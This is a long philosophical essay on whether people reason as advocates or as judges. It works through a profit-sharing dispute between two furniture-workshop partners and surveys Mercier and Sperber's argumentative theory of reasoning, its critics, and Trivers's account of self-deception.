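# Self-interest and human reasoning: whether we argue as advocates, and whether critics of reason must include themselves

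## Reasoning as a judge and reasoning as an advocate

Philosophers and psychologists have two long-standing views of how people reason. One is that people reason like good judges, who weigh the evidence on both sides before reaching a verdict, and the other is that they reason like lawyers, who start with a conclusion and then look for support. Those who favour the second view usually argue that because humans depend on their standing with others and compete for status, allies and resources, they have a lot to gain from making a good case. An old reply is that people who argue this are also defending a conclusion they had already chosen.

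Suppose Ruth and Karim own a furniture workshop. Ruth put up two thirds of the money and finds the customers. Karim makes most of the furniture, and last year he worked 60 per cent of the hours. They were friends when they started, so they never wrote down how to split the profits. Now they have quarrelled about something else and have £90,000 to divide. Ruth thinks profit is the return on money at risk, which makes her share £60,000. Karim thinks profit comes from work, which makes his share £54,000, so together they are claiming £24,000 more than there is to divide.

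Neither of them is lying. Many businesses divide profits by capital and many others by labour, and Ruth and Karim could each defend their principle to a stranger without embarrassment. But the stranger ought to be suspicious that each partner has arrived at the principle that gives them the larger share. If Karim had put up the money and Ruth had worked the hours, they would quite likely have swapped principles and argued for them just as sincerely.

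### Reasoning and interest

In everyday speech, "reasoning" covers almost any thinking, but this dispute requires a narrower definition. The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason* (2011), distinguish reasoning from inference, which is any process that produces a new mental representation from existing ones. Most inference goes unnoticed. When Karim hears Ruth shut the office door and knows that she is still angry, he has made an inference but could not say how. When he tells himself that he worked 60 per cent of the hours, that the hours made the furniture, and that he should therefore have 60 per cent of the profit, he has both the conclusion and the grounds for it in mind. He is reasoning, which means producing and assessing reasons for a conclusion, aloud or silently.

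An advocate uses reasoning to support a conclusion he or she already favours, while a judge uses it to find out which conclusion the evidence supports. Both use the same ability, and one person may switch between them in an afternoon. Advocates don't need a listener, since they can rehearse their case alone.

Self-interest is what a person stands to gain or lose, in money or otherwise, whether or not they know it. The English philosopher Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), gave three causes of quarrel among men: gain, safety and reputation. He thought they would fight for reputation over trifles such as a word, a smile or "a different opinion". Ruth might give up £5,000 without much pain and still refuse to agree that Karim is the one who really built the business. Her sister lent her part of the capital and will want to know the outcome. The staff are also watching, and some will have to take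 a side.

Because this definition counts status, reputation and allies as interests, an onlooker can find some interest behind almost any conclusion, even a generous one. If Ruth offers an equal split, for example, perhaps she wants to look generous. The fact that Ruth had an interest in her conclusion is therefore only weak evidence that the interest led her to it.

### Lies, mistakes and what lies between them

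Lying is the easiest case to recognize. Ruth remembers putting in £30,000 but tells Karim it was £40,000, and she intends him to believe her.

Honest error is at the other end. The bookkeeper has counted one of Ruth's payments twice, and Ruth believes the total. She gains from the mistake, but that isn't why she believes it, provided she would have believed an error against her just as readily. If she would have checked an unfavorable total line by line but accepted this one because she liked it, her error isn't an honest one.

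Honest error can also regularly favour the person who makes it. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, the philosopher points out that perfectly rational people can end up with false beliefs because they met selective or misleading evidence, or trusted the wrong sources. Ruth was present for every call she made to a customer, but she was at home for most of the evenings Karim spent at the bench. That alone could lead her to overrate her own part, without any wish influencing her judgment. Hobbes noticed something similar when he wrote that men think themselves wise because "they see their own wit at hand, and other mens at a distance".

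Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish for a particular conclusion. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, uses the term more broadly, to include reasoning from a wish to be accurate, whatever the answer. The trouble comes from what Kunda calls directional goals, where the person wants a particular conclusion. On Kunda's account, such a goal works mainly by affecting how people search their memories. They look for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and don't notice that a different wish would have turned up different ones. So they keep an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda takes from earlier psychologists. Ruth, thinking over the year, remembers the three big customers she brought in but doesn't think of the month she spent away.

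There is a limit to how far self-interest sways reasoning. Kunda holds that people try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. Ruth, for example, isn't tempted to claim the whole £90,000, and she may well give in if Karim finds an old email in which she proposed equal shares.

Kunda also reports that critics in the 1970s argued that every experiment on motivated reasoning up to then could be explained another way. People might have drawn self-serving conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. An observer may be unable to tell whether Ruth was swayed by a wish or misled by what she happened to see without knowing what she would have concluded if the opposite conclusion had served her interest.

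In a different version of events, Ruth fixed on £60,000 in the car on the night of the quarrel, because she was angry and because it would clear her overdraft. She thought of the theory about money at risk later, on Sunday. This is rationalisation, which means finding reasons for a conclusion that one favours on other grounds.

In *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, the philosopher D'Cruz distinguishes rationalization from other kinds of irrationality using two people the philosopher Adam Elga describes. One is Elga's friend Daria, who grants that the studies tell against astrology but still believes in it because the belief makes her happy. Evidence does not constrain her at all. The other is Elga himself. He accepts the research showing that most people overrate themselves, and he lowers his opinion of himself while he thinks about it. By the time he makes dinner, he has returned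 to his original opinion.

A rationaliser differs from both Daria and Elga because the evidence always constrains him, but only in part. D'Cruz's example is Fred, whose paper a journal has rejected with long and detailed comments. Fred answers each comment by saying that his work is too heterodox, that nobody can be expected to read everything, or that the referees are conservative, lazy or planning to steal his ideas. Unlike Daria, he would never say that he believes in his paper because doing so cheers him up, and unlike Elga, he can face the criticism without wavering. But he couldn't blame the font, because although he is after plausibility rather than truth, he needs a story that sounds like honest inquiry. D'Cruz lists the usual ways of getting one, which are to bring in considerations that only look relevant, give relevant ones too much weight, or rely on factual claims that are hard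 to check.

D'Cruz goes further and holds that Fred is pretending to deliberate, and that people like him often know that their reasons fall short. This seems less secure, because D'Cruz infers it largely from the contempt we feel for such people, and contempt is better evidence of what onlookers suspect than of what Fred knows. Other writers apply the word "rationalization" to people who have no idea of their real motives. That wider use is safer, and it requires that the conclusion came before the reasons and did not depend on them.

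Self-deception is the state of holding a flattering or convenient belief because one's own mind has handled the evidence unevenly. D'Cruz contrasts rationalisation with the philosopher Al Mele's account of self-deception, which is based on how much different mistakes would hurt. Suppose the workshop lost its best customer, and Karim wonders whether his late deliveries were to blame. If he wrongly decides that they were, he suffers for nothing, but if he wrongly decides that they weren't, he hardly notices. So he asks for a great deal of evidence before he will believe he was to blame and very little before he will believe he wasn't, and he concludes that he wasn't although the evidence he has points the other way. On this account, Karim need not intend to fool himself or secretly know the truth. Unlike Fred, he was really trying to find it.

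### The lawyer, the press secretary and the propagandist

Writers on this subject keep reaching for the same few professions, and the comparisons aren't interchangeable.

A client's interest fixes a lawyer's conclusion before the lawyer has looked at the evidence, and a lawyer who then concluded in favour of the other side would be failing at the job. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Haidt (2001) compares moral reasoning to a lawyer's work in this respect, because he thinks it usually comes after the moral judgement. The comparison fits Ruth less well, since in the workshop she is both lawyer and client and may not realise that she is representing herself, whereas real lawyers know whom they represent. Real lawyers also face an opposing lawyer in front of someone who decides the case, while Ruth has Karim to oppose her but nobody to decide between them.

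A press secretary must make someone else's decision look sensible to reporters who remember what the office said last week. A press secretary therefore has to consider reputation, which a lawyer arguing a single case can largely ignore. Haidt (2012), in *The Righteous Mind*, reports a similar comparison by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who likens people to politicians maintaining an attractive moral identity before several constituencies at once. Ruth has at least three constituencies (Karim, her sister and the staff), and the reasons that would satisfy her sister may not satisfy the staff.

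Propaganda, in the broad sense, is any attempt to shape an audience's beliefs for some purpose other than informing it of the truth, and it does not require a single false statement. Ruth could hand Karim a sober spreadsheet that lists every payment she ever made but has no column for hours. A calm tone can also mislead, as in Williams's example on Hear This Idea of calling torture "enhanced interrogation". Some propagandists hardly care whether the audience believes their words. D'Cruz recalls the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator, who praises the Founding Fathers at length but doesn't care what his listeners think of them, as long as they take him for a patriot.

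All of these professionals know what they are paid to do, but Ruth mostly thinks she is just working out what is fair.

### An old suspicion

The idea that people reason as advocates is older than experimental psychology. Hobbes observed that men appeal from custom to reason and from reason to custom "as it serves their turn". He thought this explained why they dispute endlessly about right and wrong but hardly at all about lines and figures, which don't get in the way of anyone's ambition or profit. He wrote that if it had been against rulers' interests that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles, they would have suppressed the doctrine as far as they could by burning all the books of geometry.

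Hume said in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He meant that reason alone cannot move us to act, although the line sounds like the suspicion that we reason as advocates. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and without some such desire he would do nothing about the sum. Hume even says that our passions give way as soon as we see that they rest on a false supposition, which is close to the opposite of what we would expect if reason were their lawyer. He comes nearer to the lawyer picture in the book's introduction, where he complains that in learned disputes "'tis not reason, which carries the prize, but eloquence".

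Benjamin Franklin gave a comic example of reasoning as an advocate. As a young man he had stopped eating animals, and he regarded catching fish as a kind of unprovoked murder. Then his ship was becalmed off Block Island, and the crew caught a great many cod, which smelled very good in the pan. He hesitated until he remembered seeing smaller fish in the stomachs of larger ones. If fish ate one another, he saw no reason not to eat them, and he dined heartily. "So convenient a thing it is to be a reasonable creature," he concluded, since one can always find or make a reason for what one wants to do.

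### Three claims that people run together

Franklin's story shows that a person can reason as an advocate. People often take stories like it to show much more, so it helps to distinguish three claims.

The most modest claim is that people sometimes reason as advocates. Almost nobody would deny this as a description of how people behave. The open questions are how often they do so and under what conditions. People plainly can reason as judges too. Kunda describes an experiment in which Tetlock had people judge guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those who expected to have to justify their beliefs to others were less swayed by whichever evidence came first, but only if they were told this before they saw the evidence.

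A bolder claim is that advocacy is the *function* of reasoning. Mercier and Sperber use "function" as biologists do, to mean an effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions. Human feet serve for both walking and running, but they are better suited to walking, so walking is their main function. Mercier and Sperber likewise claim that the main function of reasoning is argument. This is a claim about evolutionary history, and either it or the more modest claim could be true without the other. People might argue like lawyers as a by-product of an ability that evolved for something else, or the ability might have evolved for argument and since gained other uses. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, takes the second view. Evans agrees that people often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition, and allows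 that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but holds that people now also use it for reflective thought and for decisions with serious consequences.

The conclusion that reasoning therefore cannot be trusted needs a further premise, that an ability suited to persuading people is a poor one for finding out what is true. That premise is open to doubt. Listeners have interests of their own and don't like being fooled, so good arguments may be among the better means of persuading them. Mercier and Sperber themselves think that exchanging arguments makes communication more reliable on the whole. An advocate may also be right; perhaps two thirds is the fair share. And "cannot be trusted" could mean anything from distrusting Ruth's reasoning about her own money when nobody has checked it to distrusting everyone's reasoning about everything.

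*We Are Confused, Maladapted Apes Who Need Enlightenment*, an essay on the views of the writer David Pinsof, presents a bleak version of the idea that people reason as advocates. In his view, the ideals people profess are public relations. They want status, reputation, power, sex and resources, and they reason very well when judged by how they pursue those goals. Pinsof includes intellectuals, who he says like to blame the world's troubles on misunderstanding because understanding is what they have to offer. He writes essays himself, so this criticism may apply to him too. The legal scholar Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning*, notes that wishes can steer even slow and careful analysis, including that of expert scientists, and calls the finding humbling, unless we see it only in people who disagree with us.

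Anyone who argues that human reasoning serves the reasoner's interests is also reasoning and has interests too. The reflexive objection is that their doubts about human reasoning must therefore apply to their own arguments for those doubts.

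## The theory that reasoning evolved for persuading and justifying

How serious this objection is depends on what the critic thinks reasoning is for. It is a serious problem if reasoning evolved for fooling other people, but if it evolved so that people could check what others tell them, the critic can invite everyone to check the argument. Mercier and Sperber think their argumentative theory is much more about checking, although several early commentators took it to be about fooling people.

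In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, a summary of their 2017 book, Mercier and Sperber (2019) begin by asking why only humans have reason if it is as powerful as philosophers have often supposed. They also ask why reason is so biased and prone to mistakes if its function is to find the truth. They answer that it serves a need that arises only among creatures who talk and cooperate as much as humans do.

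### Why listeners need reasons

A year before the quarrel, Karim tells Ruth that the price of oak is about to jump and that the workshop should buy £8,000 worth now. If he is right, they will both gain. But Ruth knows that Karim would rather work in oak than in anything else, and she thinks he might exaggerate the chance of a price rise.

Mercier and Sperber start from a point biologists make about animal signals, that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it. Otherwise speakers would stop speaking or listeners would stop listening. A speaker gains by having some effect on the listener, whether or not what he says is true, but a listener gains only if what she hears is close enough to the truth. Some signals guarantee their own honesty. A stag must be strong to carry big antlers, and anyone who says "I am not mute" proves it by speaking. A sentence like "oak is going up" carries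 no such guarantee.

Listeners therefore need ways to filter what other people tell them, which Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. They can consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Three-year-olds already take some account of competence, and children learn to distrust ill-meaning speakers between the ages of three and six. Listeners can also check whether the message fits what they already believe.

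Vigilance can lead people to reject true claims. If Ruth doesn't trust Karim enough, she will ignore his warning that the price will jump, and if he is right, they will both be poorer. Karim could try to raise her trust, perhaps by reminding her that he predicted the last price rise. Or he could point out that their supplier closed one of its two yards last month and that its main rival has stopped taking new customers. Ruth can check both facts. If she accepts them and still denies that the price will rise, her beliefs no longer fit together well. Karim has given her an argument, which she can assess without deciding how far to trust him.

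When listeners check for coherence, speakers benefit from displaying it. Listeners then benefit from being able to tell good displays from bad ones. Mercier and Sperber compare the result, at least in some cultures, to an arms race.

The argument Karim gives Ruth may not be what convinced him. Perhaps he heard something in the supplier's voice on the telephone. People don't notice most of their inferences, so he can't show Ruth how he reached his belief. He needs a separate ability to find reasons that would persuade her. Mercier and Sperber think this ability is intuitive too, since in the end people just see that one thing is a reason for another. Most people who consider Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" find it convincing straight away, although philosophers still disagree about whether it is a good argument and, if so, why.

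The book adds a second function, justification. Humans depend on partners outside the family and choose them largely by reputation, much of which they learn through gossip. People whose conduct looks bad therefore have a motive to explain it, and others have reason to judge the explanation. Because the theory now covers justifying as well as persuading, Mercier and Sperber prefer to call it "interactionist". Ruth's principle about money at risk can serve both purposes. It may persuade Karim, and if it doesn't, it may still convince the staff that she isn't merely greedy.

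### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

If people reason in order to persuade and justify, we would expect them to reason differently when they speak than when they listen. Karim wants to buy oak, so he has little use for reasons against it. He should show a strong myside bias, the tendency to find and accept arguments for one's own position more readily than arguments against it.

Karim should also be lazy about choosing arguments. Finding the best one for a particular listener is hard work, and in conversation he can instead say the first plausible thing that occurs to him, then use Ruth's objection to decide what to say next.

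Ruth loses if she accepts a bad argument and also if she rejects a good one. She should therefore demand good arguments but be willing to change her mind when she hears one, even from a speaker she doesn't much trust. Mercier and Sperber say that people are biased and lazy when producing reasons but unbiased and demanding when evaluating other people's, at least if those reasons are meant to change their minds.

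Some evidence suggests that listeners take more care when they have something at stake. In a classic experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite, students heard arguments for a new compulsory exam. Among those who would have to take it, strong arguments were much more persuasive than weak ones.

Psychologists have often attributed the myside bias to limited working memory, since it is hard to keep in mind both a belief and the ways it might be false. Mercier and Sperber reply that people do this well when they dislike the belief. They point to a version of the selection task, a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. The solver sees four cards showing, say, E, K, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About one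 person in ten gets it right. Many choose the 4, which cannot show that the rule is false.

In the other version, the rule was a stereotype about a group of people. When the stereotype was insulting and the solvers belonged to the group, more than half got the answer right, compared with fewer than a fifth in every other condition. The insulted solvers had the same kind of puzzle and presumably no better memories, but they wanted the rule to be false. Their interest in the answer made them better at testing the rule, so self-interest can sometimes improve reasoning.

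### Rejecting one's own arguments

If people criticise other people's arguments more than their own, that may be because the other arguments are worse. To get round this problem, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tricked people into judging their own arguments as if a stranger had written them.

The experimenters recruited 237 people in the United States through an online marketplace and paid them 70 cents each for about ten minutes' work. Each participant solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers and writing down why. She then saw each problem again with a reminder of her earlier answer. She was also shown an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change her mind. On the fourth problem, the experimenters told her that she had given an answer she had not given, and presented her real answer and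 argument as someone else's.

Of those who didn't notice the swap, 56 per cent rejected their own argument and kept the answer the experimenters had substituted for theirs. They rejected their argument more often when their original answer had been wrong (66 per cent) than when it had been right (41 per cent). As a result, the share with the right answer rose from 41 to 62 per cent.

Perhaps they did better only because they were seeing the problem for a second time. To address this, Trouche and colleagues ran a second experiment with 174 people, who first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then saw the problem again, wrote an argument and could change their answer. Few did. On the key problem, 141 people kept their quick answer and 23 changed it, and those who had started with a wrong answer were hardly more likely to change (17 per cent) than those who had started with a right one (13 per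 cent). After the swap, 58 per cent of those who didn't notice it rejected their own argument, including 69 per cent of those who had been wrong and 43 per cent of those who had been right.

About half the participants in each experiment said afterwards that they had noticed the trick, and the main analysis leaves them out. They had tended to do well on the problems, so some of those who remained may just not have been paying much attention, as Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests. Inattention alone wouldn't explain why they rejected arguments for wrong answers more often than arguments for right ones. But the exclusion does mean that the result comes from the less careful half of the sample.

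The figures of 41 and 43 per cent are more worrying because these people had found the right answer. When they were told they had given a wrong answer and were shown their own argument for the right one, they stuck with the wrong answer. Some of their arguments may have been poor even though the answers were right, so a demanding listener could have rejected a few of them. Still, it looks as though many people defend whatever they take to be their own position, even when they have only just read on a screen that it is theirs. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, which describes a study using the same method, compares this to academics who look up their old papers to find out what they think about a subject. So listeners were better judges than speakers, as the theory requires, but they were still quite biased.

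How far listeners fall short matters because Mercier and Sperber accept that it could refute their theory. In a symposium on their book in the journal *Teorema*, the psychologist Ira Noveck asked them what would prove them wrong. In *Replies to Critics* (2019), they answered that the theory would be wrong if evidence showed that people are deeply biased against reasons that challenge their views.

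A well-known 1979 experiment may be an example of biased evaluation. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with almost identical methods, and each side thought the study it disagreed with was much worse. Mercier and Sperber say these people were producing arguments to defend an opinion they already had, not really evaluating the studies. That may well be so, but if finding fault with a study counts as producing arguments whenever the reader is biased, no experiment could ever show biased evaluation.

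Trouche, Shao and Mercier tested this more directly by giving people equally strong arguments from sources they strongly trusted or distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how people rated the arguments. Mercier and Sperber call this result preliminary.

### Why this is not a theory of manipulation

Some commentators thought that Mercier and Sperber had reduced reasoning to rhetoric, which is understandable given how much had been said about biased speakers. In *Argumentation*, their reply to the commentators, Mercier and Sperber (2011) insist that reasoning also has an epistemic function, which is to help people form true beliefs. Speakers want to persuade, but listeners want to be well informed. If listeners couldn't tell good arguments from bad, speakers would have no reason to offer good ones, and the theory would make no evolutionary sense. Mercier and Sperber admit that their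 original article had much more about speakers than about listeners, which they attribute to the research available at the time.

Mercier and Sperber say that people argue for whatever it would benefit them to have others believe. A speaker may use a bad argument in the hope that nobody notices, say things the audience can't follow, or play on their emotions. But these tricks work only as long as listeners fall for them, and listeners have good reason to avoid being fooled.

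The philosopher Andy Norman objected that if reasoning served only the speaker, listeners would soon learn to ignore it. Wald and Smith, two of the theory's rivals, defend it against this objection in *Collectivized Intellectualism*. They say that Norman is thinking of a used-car salesman, whereas the typical speaker in the theory is looking for a partner. In their example, Jim has found a large supply of food that takes two people to gather. Sally doesn't know him well enough to take his word for it. If he can give her good reasons to believe him, they will both eat.

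On this account, a speaker's bias does little harm as long as somebody is listening critically. It becomes a problem when people reason alone, or among friends who already agree with them, because nobody then scrutinizes their biased and lazy arguments. Ruth is in this position when she goes over her case for £60,000 in her car on the night of the quarrel.

### Does it pay to push one's own beliefs?

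Mercier and Sperber rely heavily on the myside bias as evidence, but Dogramaci (2020) argues in *What is the Function of Reasoning?* that they haven't explained it. Karim would benefit from being able to make Ruth believe whatever suited him. But the myside bias leads him to find reasons for what he already believes, and he may not benefit from Ruth believing it too. If he knows where to get cheap oak, for instance, he might be better off keeping it to himself.

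Dogramaci considers two people who disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow. If they have the same evidence, neither gains by converting the other, since each is equally likely to have misjudged it. If one of them has extra evidence and knows it, that person can just share it, without any need for biased reasoning. If neither knows whose evidence is better, always pushing one's own view will spread the worse view as often as the better one. Mercier, who read a draft, suggested that both people should begin by assuming that they are right and let their listeners sort out who is. Dogramaci doesn't see why this would be more efficient than being readier to give way.

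The weather example is a little unfair to the theory, because nothing in the example depends on what the other person does. Karim, by contrast, can't buy £8,000 worth of oak without Ruth. He believes the price will rise, so buying now seems to him the best plan, and to get her help he has to convince her that the price will rise. People can only plan using the beliefs they have, so in joint projects they will usually want their partner to believe what they themselves believe.

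However, that answer doesn't explain why people are also biased when they argue about theology or the politics of distant countries, where they don't need the listener's help with anything. It might explain more if people's beliefs already favoured their own interests, as they would if the biologist Robert Trivers is right that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better.

The bias may instead come from the task of advocacy, whatever the speaker believes. In a commentary printed with Mercier and Sperber's article, Wolfe reports asking people to write essays for or against a proposal. The essays were just as one-sided when the writers were arguing against their own opinion. This would help answer Dogramaci's objection, since such a bias could serve any conclusion a speaker wanted to put across. Mercier and Sperber don't adopt this explanation. They reply that Wolfe's participants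 had ready-made arguments, and so never faced the really hard task of thinking up arguments against their own views.

Wolfe also found that essays persuade readers better when they mention the other side and rebut it, which is a problem for the theory that the myside bias evolved for persuasion. Mercier and Sperber reply that writing essays is no more a basic skill of argument than writing novels is a basic skill of language. In a conversation, the other person brings up the other side.

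They offer a different defence, based on the division of labour. In an example from the book that Dogramaci quotes, two engineers, Ella and Dick, must choose a design for a bridge they will build together. Ella prefers a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. Each could study the pros and cons of both designs. But if each argues for one design and then listens to the other, each needs to find only half as many arguments.

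Dogramaci grants that this argument may have some merit for bridges, and perhaps for mathematics, where someone who spends a lifetime trying to prove one conjecture may find useful results that a more even-handed person would miss. But the reasons for and against most everyday choices aren't hard to find. When we miss them, he says, the cause is usually the myside bias itself. The example also doesn't explain why a mind should work better when it argues for only one side.

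Dogramaci also wonders why evolution left us so poor at reasoning alone. He contrasts this with our eyes, which respond only to a narrow band of light because they first evolved in water, where that band travels better than the rest. A similar explanation of bad solitary reasoning would have to show that our ancestors had little use for reasoning well alone, and nobody has shown that. Mercier and Sperber allow that thinking alone may have brought some benefits. They also attribute much of what a solitary hunter needs, such as foreseeing what will happen, to imagination and other abilities that they don't count as reasoning. This makes the puzzle smaller, though partly by defining reasoning narrowly.

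He complains that the theory's account of justification is hardly an explanation. He thinks saying that we give reasons to manage our reputations is like saying that we sleep in order to rest. If people often make up their reasons afterwards, as Mercier and Sperber say they do, how could those reasons help anyone decide whom to trust?

The book's three-and-a-half-page section on this suggests an answer when it describes giving reasons as a way of "expressing commitments" and "creating mutual expectations". Ruth may have thought of her principle on Sunday, long after she settled on £60,000. But once she has told Karim and the staff that profit belongs to whoever put up the money, she will find it awkward to say otherwise in a year when Karim has put up most of it. They can therefore learn something from her reason about what she will do next year, even if it doesn't explain what she did this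 year. How much they can learn depends on how strictly people hold one another to the reasons they give, and the theory needs evidence about that.

### Hunting in packs

Wald and Smith agree with Mercier and Sperber that reasoning works best in groups, but they disagree about its purpose. They hold that reasoning evolved to help individuals gain knowledge and make better decisions, as philosophers traditionally supposed, but to do so in groups. They call this view collectivised intellectualism.

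They compare it to wolves hunting in packs. Each wolf joins the pack to feed itself and its young, so we need not suppose that evolution favoured the good of the pack at the wolf's expense. Wolves that evolved to hunt in packs may also be poor hunters on their own.

In this account, groups have two advantages over solitary reasoners. Their members can divide the search for arguments, as Ella and Dick do, and they can catch each other's mistakes. An early slip in a long chain of reasoning affects every later step, and the person who made it will find it hard to notice, but a second person is unlikely to make the same one. Engineers run one calculation on several independent computers for the same reason. The myside bias is useful in a group whose members start with different opinions, because it makes each member build the best case for their own option, and the group then hears a good case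 for each.

Since both theories fit what psychologists have found in living people, Wald and Smith look to the past. Early humans probably lived in bands of a few hundred at most and seldom dealt with strangers. So Jim would usually be talking to people who knew him and could refuse to work with him again if he lied. This threat might fail when the stakes were very high, as with a thief who runs off with the proceeds of a once-in-a-lifetime robbery, or very low, as with a friend who never pays for the coffee. But Wald and Smith think the high-stakes cases were too rare, and the low-stakes ones too trivial, to have driven the evolution of something as complex as reasoning. Decisions about where to look for food and when to move camp, by contrast, came up all the time.

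This argument treats mistrust mainly as a fear of lies. Sally might be sure Jim is honest and still think he has misread the tracks. Punishment does little about honest mistakes, which must have been at least as common in a small band as anywhere else. Mercier and Sperber themselves say that most arguments are about small local matters, such as who left the door open or whether to walk or take the bus. People can argue about those without suspecting one another of dishonesty.

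So the vigilance theory can still hold for a small band, but only by becoming more like the rival theory. When Sally uses Jim's argument to discover his mistake, they are doing what Wald and Smith say reasoning is for. It is still disputed whether our ancestors argued mainly to get their way or mainly to find things out, and they left no record of which. Wald and Smith say they wouldn't object to a mixture of the two. The dispute hardly matters when deciding how far to trust Ruth's reasoning in the car, because on either theory she is an advocate who needs somebody to answer her.

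### How much the theory covers

Mascarenhas (2019), reviewing Mercier and Sperber's *The Enigma of Reason* in the *Teorema* symposium, accepts most of what the book says about reasons but thinks it tries to explain too much. Mascarenhas's example is a familiar puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, most people feel at once that it must be ten cents, although the answer is five. They feel this before they have looked for any reasons, so a theory about exchanging reasons can't explain it. Discussing the puzzle with friends may get you to the right answer, but ten cents may still feel right.

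Mascarenhas concludes that the book does not undermine decades of research on such intuitions, and that these intuitions may well exist to help individuals judge and decide. Mercier and Sperber largely agree. They say that their theory was only ever about reasons, and that they were arguing against the view that deliberate reasoning exists to correct our intuitions. This considerably narrows the suspicion about advocacy, which gives no grounds for doubting what people see or remember, or most of what they work out without thinking about it.

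Macchi and Bagassi, also in the symposium, questioned whether good arguments win. They used a problem about a man who buys a horse for, say, £60, sells it for £70, buys it back for £80 and sells it again for £90. He has made £20. Some people say £10, because they think he lost £10 when he bought the horse back for more than he had sold it for. Showing these people the correct sum didn't change their minds. They changed their minds only when someone explained why this loss was imaginary. Mercier and Sperber point out that this was not a group discussion, in which people could have raised the loss as an objection and had it answered. They concede that if arguments failed like this more often than they succeeded, it would be a serious problem for their theory.

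Karolina Prochownik applied the theory to itself, asking why, if good arguments tend to win, the view that reason serves the solitary thinker lasted for about two thousand years. Mercier and Sperber reply that people are good at arguing but bad at thinking about argument, and consistently underestimate how much a group gains by it. Sperber (2017), in *The Function of Reason*, says that great scientific discoveries were the work of many people over generations, some of them luckier than others in what they tried, whereas the usual picture of reason is Rodin's *Thinker*, sitting alone. Mercier and Sperber say they are hopeful that their own theory will win in the end.

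Prochownik also suggested that people might use reasons to find out who is on their side. Mercier and Sperber agree that people do this, but they deny that reasoning evolved for it, because a plain statement of opinion or a religious or political badge would show a person's loyalties just as well.

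## Status, self-deception and the supply of justifications

Anyone can wear a badge, so it shows little more than which side the wearer is on. A person who argues well for her side also shows that she is clever and worth having as an ally. On a more cynical account of reasoning than Mercier and Sperber's, people argue in large part because they are competing for status and support, and they argue better when they believe what they say.

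The writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson defend an account of this kind in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They start from the observation that people compete to speak. This would be odd if people talked mainly to exchange information, because the listener gains information and the speaker gives it away. Simler and Hanson think speakers are showing off to people who might want them as friends, allies or lovers. They compare a good talker to someone who keeps pulling useful tools out of a backpack. The listener may be glad to get the tools, but he would be even happier to have a friend with a backpack like that.

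Showing off gives speakers some reason to be right, because a listener who is choosing a friend should care whether the speaker's tools work. It also gives them a reason to be impressive, which is often easier. When Ruth explains to the staff that profit is the return on money at risk, they learn that she can hold her own in an argument, though they may not learn much about profit.

Simler and Hanson also say that people hide such motives from themselves, and that institutions depend on these motives. They argue, for example, that people use medicine partly to show that they care for one another. They rely on a large American experiment in which families who got free care used much more of it without becoming noticeably healthier on average. That suggests some care is wasteful, but families who expected too much of medicine would have behaved the same way, so the waste alone doesn't show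 that they had a hidden motive.

### Trivers's argument for self-deception

Simler and Hanson's explanation of why people hide their motives from themselves draws heavily on Trivers. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* recounts that he first suggested the idea in 1976, in a foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*.

His first premise is that deceiving other people often benefits the deceiver. A man who seems tougher than he is can avoid a fight, and a swindler ends up with other people's money. The second premise is that being deceived is harmful, so people watch for deception and punish it. Liars therefore need to hide the signs of lying, which is hard while they know they are lying. They may be nervous, and they have to keep both the true version of events and the false one in mind. Someone who believes the false version has neither problem. So if people gained more by fooling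 others than they lost by being wrong, natural selection would have favoured those who tend to believe whatever it suits them to have others believe.

The fullest statement of the theory is by von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They add that people who deceive themselves may be punished less if they are found out. Karim will presumably be less angry to discover that Ruth put in £30,000 and not £40,000 if she really believed the higher figure. They also argue that people who overrate themselves gain from looking confident, even when they aren't trying to convince anyone of a particular falsehood.

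This raises the old puzzle of how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind is divided, since people have unconscious memories and attitudes as well as conscious ones, and control some mental processes while others run automatically. Ruth might honestly not remember the month she spent away and still steer the conversation to avoid it.

The premise that listeners can detect lies is open to doubt, because people in laboratory studies are only slightly better than chance at spotting them. If listeners are that bad at it, liars don't need to fool themselves. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, reply that laboratory studies may underrate listeners, since outside the laboratory people try to deceive spouses, recruiters and loan officers. A spouse has had years of practice at reading the other's face. But a spouse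 also knows many of the facts, and sincerity doesn't help when the listener can check a claim against a bank statement. The argument therefore works best for claims that are hard to check, such as who contributed most to a business.

In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, Trivers lists several forms self-deception may take, including an inflated view of oneself, false stories about one's intentions and "ego-biased social theory". Ruth's theory of profit could be an example of the last.

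Lewens (2013), reviewing Trivers's book on self-deception in *Better to go to bed lonely than to wake up guilty*, calls the basic idea reasonable but thinks Trivers stretches it much too far. One of Trivers's examples is an airline pilot who let his teenage son sit at the controls. The boy jerked them so hard that the autopilot switched off, and 75 people died. Lewens sees a foolish risk here but no self-deception. Trivers also thinks that political leaders often succeed by persuading people that something is in their interest when it isn't, and that this involves self-deception. Lewens points out that the leaders may simply share their followers' mistakes.

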